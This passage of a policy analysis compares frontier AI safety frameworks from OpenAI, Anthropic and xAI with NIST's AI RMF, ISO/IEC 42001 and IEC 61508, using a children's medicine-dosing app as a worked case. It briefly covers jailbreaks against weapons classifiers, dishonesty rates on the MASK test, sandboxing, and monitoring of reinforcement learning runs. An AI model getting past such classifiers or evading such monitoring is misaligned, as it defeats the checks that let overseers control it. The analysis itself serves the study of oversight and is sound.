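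xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closest to the numerical pass marks in the Chinese standard. Before release, its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and their dishonesty rate on a test called MASK must be under one in two. The honesty mark would let through a model that is dishonest 49 percent of the time. The biology mark is stricter, but an attacker can keep asking. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one answer with probability

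1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. Still, a rate per question is a poor measure of how reliably the model keeps refusing when a person rephrases.

Although they are separate documents, several of the policies cover much of a model's development and use. Microsoft runs a first check on a model's abilities during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, then at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. OpenAI's policy covers powerful agents that only its own staff use. Amazon lists a review of training data among its safeguards, the kind of step Moonshot took with its hacking data.

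### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its policy to a real model. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the version METR compared, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be at that level in cybersecurity. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

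Reaching the threshold took a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which is more than any company would spend for appearances. But the clause on halting is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI writes the specification for lifting the halt. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that August. The new text may well be stricter, since a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, helped prompt it, but the company was rewriting its rules while deciding how they applied to its next flagship.

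In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorted the company's safeguards by stage. During research OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal use it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely, and after public release it adds protections against misuse. But METR had reported in October that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, when METR and Redwood Research began an outside test in 2026. OpenAI wrote the same month that it now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

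### Anthropic's earlier promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks and the clearest example of how a company's promise can change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons required ASL-3 safeguards.

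If Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model. Judged by the six questions, this was a strong rule because it had a trigger, an action, a stage and a consequence for failure, although Anthropic did most of the checking itself.

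Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote in the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version broadened the exception.

Anthropic's log of changes to its policy shows that the company struggled to keep even small commitments in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One set of evaluations was three days late, some left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses created little risk, which is plausible. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the old schedule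 had led to rushed work.

The change in May 2025 is harder to dismiss because Anthropic made it just before activating ASL-3 for the first time that same month. The company excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of ordinary users.

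### Plans, recommendations and goals

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to stop. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while the others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

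The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and is still the latest version on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. It states openly what is and isn't a commitment. Anthropic writes of the items in the industry column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets for the company's safety work, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The Risk Report, also new, comes out every three to six months and explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead.

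As in a technical standard, the verbs show how firm each commitment is. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It only "expects" to meet the industry recommendation for the same threat, which calls for a strong argument that its models won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For AI that can automate research, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't guarantee how safe the result will be.

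According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The old policy would eventually have required security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but the new one makes this a recommendation for the industry.

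Anthropic has also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no row for cyberattacks, although the ability to carry them out put Astra at OpenAI's highest level.

### Karnofsky's account from inside

The best evidence of how the old policy affected people's work comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, working mainly on the policy and reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out. He then led the rewrite. He is judging his own work in public, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the details, but he admits to faults that a company would normally keep quiet about.

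Karnofsky believes that without something like Anthropic's old policy, its models would be much easier to jailbreak (trick into bypassing their safeguards) on the subject of weapons. ASL-3 was largely why researchers prioritized classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous help. He gives more weight to what happened outside the research teams. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions got blocked, decided who should be exempt, and persuaded partner companies that host Claude to run the same checks. Most of these people were busy with other work, but they cooperated because there was a public target that the leadership backed and an officer tracked across departments.

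Writing up the safeguards also helped. After Anthropic published a report on how it met ASL-3, staff who wanted to relax a safeguard were told they would have to explain the change in the next edition.

Karnofsky thinks the policy has had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, but it also drew effort towards protecting model weights, especially through limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. He worries that this took effort away from duller work that would have guarded against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what they were aiming for, and some thought the standard covered theft by someone with authorised access.

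Karnofsky says the levels above ASL-3 did the most damage. They seemed to call for defences against state-backed attackers within about two years, which he considers impossible without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could pursue long shots, or improve things gradually and hope the deadline never came. If Anthropic had found that a model had reached the next threshold, it would have had to slow down or stop, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call, but he felt the pressure. He also warns that people who consider a safeguard unreasonable tend to follow its wording and forget its purpose.

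He concludes that a target changes behaviour when it is ambitious but achievable. This fits the cases he describes, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. Nobody knew in 2023 that strong resistance to jailbreaks was achievable. His conclusion also leaves open what a company should do when it can't achieve the safeguards a model needs, which is the situation the old promise was meant to cover.

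The Roadmap is a test of his idea. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined, by January 1, 2027, and stated only moderate confidence in meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison with reward programmes that ran from April to September. The target was hard and specific, and Anthropic met it early, though by its own assessment. Another goal was only to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than finishing them, and Anthropic reported by April 2 that it had done so.

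### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

The critics' main complaint is about trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, lists a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls asking Anthropic employees about the company's vaguer promises. The employees almost always replied that this policy, at least, was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it.

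Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had written this into it. He accepts that the company is responsible for people having thought otherwise. Both accounts are probably accurate, and together they reflect poorly on Anthropic, because people aren't warned by a footnote if staff leave it out when they describe the promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but changed their minds after studying it more closely. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that a Risk Report describing high risks won't. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company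 would drop under pressure. No existing safeguard got weaker, and the Risk Reports cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use. No other leading company reported on such models in a structured way.

Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic gave up more than its own argument required. Competition may explain why a company can't promise to stop while its rivals continue, but not why Anthropic couldn't promise a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level. Neither promise would have given a rival much of a lead.

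### What version 3.4 binds, stage by stage

| Stage | What Anthropic says it will do | What could hold up the work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Once AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research: log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Evaluation | Report tests of abilities and alignment in each Risk Report | Nothing; the policy sets no fixed tests or pass marks |
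| Internal use | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Nothing automatic; staff may already be using the model |
| Public release | Keep weapons protections at ASL-3 or better; publish a risk analysis with any significantly more capable model | Approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

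The firmest duties apply at release, and the others mostly require Anthropic to write something down. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" decisions on development as well as deployment, but the policy doesn't define the term or state when the officer must refuse. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's mission, must also approve the Risk Report.

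Under one clause of its policy, Anthropic will either keep to the safeguards as described in a Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so it can drop a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change. Anthropic's practice is better than the policy's text in places. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring during training and on a review before models go into internal use, though the policy doesn't explicitly make either a condition for proceeding.

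The promise to delay applies only when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, one that passes the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. The policy doesn't require a delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

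Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust requests a review. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The threshold for automating AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years of progress in one, for reasons that probably include automation. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. The doubled pace would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

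Anthropic replaced the old wording of this threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own private figures. That is far too close to two to settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

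On November 10, in a document for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. But the promise to delay and the compulsory outside review depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, and the policy leaves it unclear whether it does when its overall pace has met the threshold but no single model has.

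This episode gives Karnofsky's argument some support. The February definition matched the old policy's highest research threshold, and under that policy, a finding that Anthropic had reached it would have called for a pause. Once the pause requirement was gone, Anthropic made the finding early, based on a forecast. It may have been candid partly because misleading investors is illegal. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

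Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This came nine months after the company dropped its promise to stop, and it kept developing models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and still calls a pause in AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. Sceptics of written commitments can point out that Anthropic acted without one. But Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes, and it has published no condition that outsiders could use to judge that decision.

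Outsiders may soon see more of what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, including METR, that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within.

### The wrong dose under a company framework

A developer could follow its frontier safety framework fully without ever testing the model on questions about medicines. The thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control. An app that tells a parent to give a two-year-old the adult dose of paracetamol would not come close to meeting them. Cohere and NVIDIA include some narrower harms, such as illegal discrimination, but METR's list of the risks each policy covers does not include medical advice.

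The frameworks have nearly the opposite focus from the Chinese standard, whose 31 risks are mostly everyday and political harms. Anthropic describes its framework as one part of its approach to safety and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, so it is the document the app firm is most likely to see. It could require the firm to ask for the child's age and weight, or to have a pharmacist check the dosing answers before launch. The developer's guidelines for its model's behavior also matter, because they influence whether the model asks about the child before giving a dose. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. The app firm needs its own testing policy, since only the firm knows that parents will be asking.

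The same engineers have to divide their time between these documents and the frontier framework. Karnofsky isn't sure that strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects was worth more than moderate resistance on many, or that it justified the effort. Dosing errors can happen without a jailbreak. The parent asks an honest question, which a classifier built to catch people making weapons isn't designed to flag.

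## Safety spread through a risk process in NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The US government's general framework for AI starts from what a system is for and who will use it, so it can cover a parent's question about paracetamol, which company frameworks for weapons and cyberattacks do not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 under a law Congress passed in 2020. The framework is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI in any industry. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers many of the same topics but states them as requirements, using "shall", and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them.

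NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 each describe a process in which the organisation decides how safe a model has to be, and neither sets a level itself. A careless organisation can therefore complete the whole process and learn very little.

### Four functions and one safety heading

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. Under Map, an organisation establishes what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests for those harms and keeps watching for them once the system is in use. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks and prepares for incidents. Govern covers the organisation's policies and training, and who is responsible for what.

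NIST calls Govern a "cross-cutting" function and wants it "infused" through the other three. In practice, staff working on those three functions rely on decisions that managers have already made under Govern, and have to guess if managers haven't made them. For example, managers' policies determine how much risk management a system needs, and the staff who plan human oversight under Map have to follow those policies.

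NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also gives safety its own heading. It lists "safe" second among seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, between "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". A safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Like Leveson, NIST advises organisations to start on safety as early as possible, in planning and design. NIST also says risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention.

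The working part of NIST's framework has four functions, divided into 72 subcategories of a sentence or two each. Only three subcategories contain the word "safe" or "safety" in any form. One is about retiring old systems safely, another is about a "safety-first mindset", and the third, Measure 2.6, is about testing. Most of the others refer to "risk", which includes safety hazards but also lawsuits, privacy breaches and harm to the environment. An organisation may also choose which subcategories to apply, so it could say that it uses the framework while leaving out Measure 2.6.

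Each subcategory describes an outcome as already achieved, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The wording contains neither "shall" nor "should". NIST's *Attributes of the AI RMF* calls this "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". Just over half of the 72 subcategories involve documenting something, which is the easiest part for an organisation to show an outsider.

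### A medicine app from Map to Manage

Under Map 1.1, the firm behind the app that gives a parent the adult dose for a two-year-old writes down the app's purposes, its types of users and the settings in which people will use it. A careful list of users would include parents of small children, whom the model developer's documents may not mention. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that the company that builds a general model and the firm that deploys it see different risks, and that the firm may not notice when its particular use has added new ones.

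The firm also estimates how likely and how serious each harm is (Map 5.1) and decides how much risk it will tolerate (Map 1.5). The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and NIST says organisations should define a "reasonable" one where no law or industry guideline exists. NIST acknowledges that in some settings nobody yet knows how to set a tolerance, and that a risk management framework may not be of much use there.

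Suppose a firm's app answers 100,000 dosing questions a month. If the firm tolerates one dangerous answer in 100, it accepts about 1,000 a month, compared with ten if it tolerates one in 10,000. Either figure would meet a requirement to determine and document its risk tolerance.

The tolerance then determines the size of the test. Suppose the firm wants to be 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below p, and that it finds none in n test questions. Then n has to be large enough that

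(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For p = 1/100, that takes 299 questions with no dangerous answers. For p = 1/10,000, it takes about 30,000. The test questions also have to resemble what parents really ask. A pharmacist could read 299 answers in a few days, but reading 30,000 would take far longer, so a small firm will be tempted to choose the tolerance it can afford to test.

Under Measure 2.6, the system to be deployed is tested and "demonstrated to be safe", its remaining risk stays within the tolerance, and it "can fail safely", especially when it has to work beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the app, failing safely might mean sending the parent to a pharmacist whenever the child's weight is missing. In the Playbook, a companion document of suggested actions, NIST proposes stress tests within and beyond the expected conditions, tests that recreate past incidents and near misses, and regular comparison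 of the results with the tolerance. It also recommends testing in "non-optimized conditions", which for the app would include misspelt drug names and a weight given in pounds. A tester would find this guidance useful, but it doesn't specify how many questions to ask or what the pass mark should be, because NIST leaves the "precise threshold values" to human judgment.

Under Manage 1.1, "a determination is made" on whether the system serves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. NIST doesn't specify who makes it. Govern 2.3 gives executive leadership responsibility for decisions about risk, so the person who decides may well also be responsible for the launch date. Supporters of independent safety teams would object to one person having both responsibilities.

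The two subcategories also apply different tests. Measure 2.6 sets a limit on risk. For Manage 1.1, the *Manage* chapter of NIST's Playbook suggests formally weighing risks against benefits, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a risk above that limit. The framework doesn't say that a system which fails Measure 2.6 must also fail Manage 1.1. NIST also permits firms to "accept" a risk, and the Playbook suggests recalibrating tolerances as monitoring results come in. A firm could therefore run its tests first and then set its tolerance just above the result. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, which would prevent this, but it lets them work in any order once governance is in place.

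NIST's framework comes closest to setting a gate in its introductory part, outside the 72 subcategories. NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe ..." until the organisation can control the risks well enough. Neither Amazon nor NVIDIA clearly promises to stop both. But under NIST's framework, the organisation decides for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

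NIST's framework is strongest on what happens between companies and after launch. The developer documents the remaining risks for the firms that build on its model. The app firm monitors the model it has built on, so it should check again after an update. Parents can report a bad answer, someone is responsible for switching the app off if it goes wrong, and the firm tells the people affected about incidents. The Chinese standard lets the developer update its model without warning the app firm, and the company frameworks barely cover the app firm. NIST's version would address most of the gaps between the two companies that could let a wrong dose through, provided both choose to follow it.

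### Builders and checkers

NIST's *Audience* (2023) charts the people involved at each stage of a system's life. It separates those who build and use models from those who verify and validate them "as a best practice". It also includes testing specialists throughout, which allows corrections midway through development as well as a check at the end. Leveson similarly combines a specialist group with early involvement.

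The corresponding subcategory, Measure 1.3, is looser. It calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another team who reads the test report would satisfy it. NIST notes that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, but it gives the reviewer no power to delay a launch. A reviewer who reports to the head of the product also has little independence.

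### What the generative AI profile adds

NIST publishes profiles that adapt the framework to a particular technology or industry. Its generative AI profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks. One is "confabulation", the confident production of false content, which would cover the wrong dose.

The profile partly fills a gap in the original framework, where the only subcategory that mentions model training is about its environmental impact. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces lists of controls, the profile's suggested actions include verifying where training and test data came from, checking a model's cited sources before deployment, and regularly reviewing its safety guardrails. The profile also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or unsystematic tests. An app firm would be making this mistake if it assumed a model was reliable with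 toddlers because it scored well on a medical exam.

Two of the profile's other suggestions come closer to a working rule. One is to set minimum performance thresholds and review them when deciding whether to approve deployment. The other is to plan in advance how to halt the development or deployment of a system if its risk turns out to be unacceptable. A company that did both would have, at least on paper, a minimum standard that a system must meet before deployment. But the company would set that standard itself, and the profile, like the framework, is voluntary.

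### A revision without a draft

NIST is rewriting the framework, which it had originally planned to review formally by 2028. The White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST described the revision as "in progress" in August 2026, and no public draft seems to have appeared by early December. NIST will revise the Playbook after it finishes the framework.

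The instruction barely affects the safety provisions. It clearly applies to Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and probably to the line in Map 1.2 on demographic diversity. Measure 2.6 and Manage 1.1 mention none of the listed subjects. NIST may change more than it was told to, and a revision would be a good time to settle whether a system that exceeds the risk tolerance may still go ahead.

NIST has continued to publish documents that supplement the existing framework. The project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces a concept note of April 7, 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators to specific practices "to consider", so it is unlikely to be more binding than the rest of the framework.

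The name of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may be out of date. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that on September 29, 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although legal definitions stay the same for now. The next day, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's old topic page on AI under a new title, still listed the framework under its original name. A change of name would make no difference to an engineer, but it could matter to a lawyer whose contract or statute cites the framework by title.

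### How voluntary guidance acquires force

NIST writes that an organisation needs clear responsibilities and the right incentives to manage risk well, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes". The incentives have to come from a customer, a regulator or a court.

The simplest way to make guidance compulsory is to require it in a purchasing contract, as the US Defense Department has done with NIST's SP 800-171, which sets out how contractors should protect sensitive government information. A standard clause in US defence contracts has required suppliers to follow it since the end of 2017. For years suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the measures consistently. The department began phasing in certification to replace the suppliers' word in November 2025, about eight years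 after the requirement took effect.

The AI framework would be harder to use this way. The security guidance contained 110 specific requirements that a buyer could check one by one, but a clause that has a supplier "align with" the AI framework commits the supplier to very little, since the framework lets its users choose which parts to apply. To give the supplier a real requirement, a careful buyer would have to write nearly all of it, naming the subcategories it cares about and setting the tolerance. For example, a hospital buying the medicine app could require the firm to show, under Measure 2.6, that the app gives a dangerous dose in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to questions written by the hospital's own pharmacists.

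Some state laws reward companies for following NIST's framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The defence has limited value because the act mostly prohibits deliberately building AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. A company whose app gives a wrong dose by mistake hasn't broken the act, so it doesn't need the defence. The act also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what counts as compliance without a vote by Texas legislators. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, offered a defence to companies that followed either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the act before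 it took effect.

Regulators and courts can also treat voluntary guidance as a measure of reasonable care. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says another NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a forecast by a law firm that advises companies on compliance, and a court could also ignore the document.

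Banks face more direct pressure because examiners regularly inspect them. The OCC (2026), a bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with components on testing, outside vendors, internal audit and "independent challenge". These components include much of what NIST's framework covers under Measure and Manage. A bank that has kept records under NIST's framework could therefore show them to an examiner, even one who hasn't read that framework.

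### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs part of its business. It copies the layout of ISO 9001, which covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, so a company certified to either will find much of it familiar. According to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, there are also documents matching NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use many of the same records for both.

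The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, assess its risks against them and treat those that need it. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, as well as the business. It must audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct what has gone wrong. An inspector can verify each requirement, as the ISO/IEC drafting rules demand. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, just as users of NIST's framework set their own risk tolerance.

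Annex A adds 38 controls under nine headings, ranging from data and the system's life cycle to suppliers and customers. One control calls for the organisation to define how it will verify and validate a system, and by what criteria. Another calls for a check before deployment that the system meets the organisation's requirements. Safety has no heading of its own. A separate, informative annex lists it with fairness, privacy and other objectives that an organisation might consider.

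An organisation doesn't have to apply all 38 controls. It decides which ones it needs to address its risks, checks the list for any it has missed, and writes a statement of applicability giving its reasons for applying or leaving out each control. A firm that only calls another company's model, for example, might reasonably leave out a control on preparing training data. The statement of applicability is a good starting point for an outsider judging how much assurance a certificate provides, although companies don't have to publish it.

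Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. Since 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out how these bodies should audit AI management systems. The auditor first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people do what the documents describe. A serious failure blocks the certificate until the organisation has dealt with it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

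| Question | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The organisation decides to use it | The organisation decides to seek certification, often because customers want it |
| Act | Whichever of the 72 outcomes the organisation selects | Meet clauses 4 to 10; apply each of the 38 controls or justify leaving it out |
| Stage | All, in any order | All, for the systems and departments that the organisation puts in scope |
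| Pass mark | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Conformity with the clauses; for the AI system itself, the organisation's own criteria |
| Who checks | Colleagues outside the development team or independent assessors, chosen by the organisation | Internal auditors and an outside certification body |
| After a failure | Whatever the organisation decides | Corrective action, and loss of the certificate if the organisation doesn't take it |

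ISO/IEC 42001 does better than NIST's framework on the last two rows because an outside auditor can refuse to certify the management system. However, the auditor doesn't test the model, and losing the certificate doesn't take a product off the market.

Auditing the process makes sense because nobody can verify that a general chat model is safe in every use people will find for it, but an auditor can verify that the company looked for hazards, wrote down what it found and acted on it. A management system standard can therefore cover hazards for which no test exists yet, unlike the Chinese standard's 90 percent mark. However, a company can keep impeccable records and still miss hazards because it looked in the wrong place.

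Suppose the medicine app's firm seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The controls on suppliers and customers require it to settle which responsibilities are its own and which are the developer's. If it does this properly, it has to decide who must take the child's age into account. It can also consider small children in the impact assessment. If it overlooks them both times, a good auditor might notice, but the auditor's expertise is in management systems and probably not in medicine. If the firm requires 90 percent of answers to be correct and its test report shows 92 percent, the auditor has no basis in the standard for insisting on 99.9 percent.

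The standard would help more after the first complaint, and might well protect the second child. The firm would have to react to the error, find its cause and check for similar errors elsewhere, and the auditor could ask for evidence of this at the next visit.

Large AI developers hold these certificates too. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, thirteen months before it revised its scaling policy and dropped the promise to stop. The change would not in itself have breached ISO/IEC 42001, because an organisation may revise its criteria as long as it follows its own procedures. The certificate was therefore not evidence that Anthropic would keep that promise.

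### Almost no evidence on results

It is hard to find out whether either document has made any AI system safer. In its 2023 framework, NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to "future NIST activities" and encouraged users to do their own evaluations in the meantime. NIST's website collects examples of organisations that use the framework, but these are only cases that people chose to share, so they can't show how widely it is used or how well it works.

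The number of certificates would show how widely ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted, but not whether it makes products safer. Simply comparing certified and uncertified companies wouldn't show this either, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. A convincing study would give the same safety test to products from both groups before and after certification, much as Pleus and colleagues did with glucose meters. No such study seems to exist for ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework.

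The indirect evidence is mixed. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests that a written policy changes what staff do when it contains a hard but achievable target and someone keeps track of it. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for someone to be responsible, but they let the organisation choose the target. Either document could be useful to a company that sets a demanding target, but without one it would probably improve the company's records without changing the system itself.

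## Functional safety standards and requirements for every stage

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. A sensor that makes a valve close when tank pressure gets too high provides functional safety, but a thicker tank wall does not. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, leaves the choice of risk tolerance to others, as do NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike those two, it then turns that choice into a limit on how often a protective system may fail, and it sets duties for the engineers who specify, build, test, run and alter the system.

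Before the 1980s, industrial plants used simple electrical relays for safety shutdowns. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they could trust software with the job, because a fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of its functional safety standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. The current edition, from 2010, has seven parts, four normative and three informative.

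### From a hazard to a number

The standard divides a system's life into 16 phases, from the first concept to disposal. Engineers start by studying the machine or plant that might hurt someone, before designing its protection. In the final draft of Part 1, the IEC (1997) requires them to look for hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and misuse. They must work out how each accident could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They must also consider removing the hazard.

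A common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Specialists in design, operation and maintenance go through a plant section by section, combining a property such as pressure or flow with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For "more pressure" in a tank, they ask what could cause it (perhaps an outlet valve that closes by mistake), what would follow and what protection already exists.

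One hazard analysis is rarely enough. In an example from the IEC draft, engineers first consider that a valve could fail open or closed. When they later examine the detailed design of its controls, they find that it can also oscillate between the two. If a later decision undermines the basis of an earlier one, they must analyse the hazards again.

The required reliability then follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that the pressure in a tank rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that the tolerable rate of explosions is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Each dangerous rise is a demand on the safety function that closes the inlet valve. The largest share of demands on which the function may fail is

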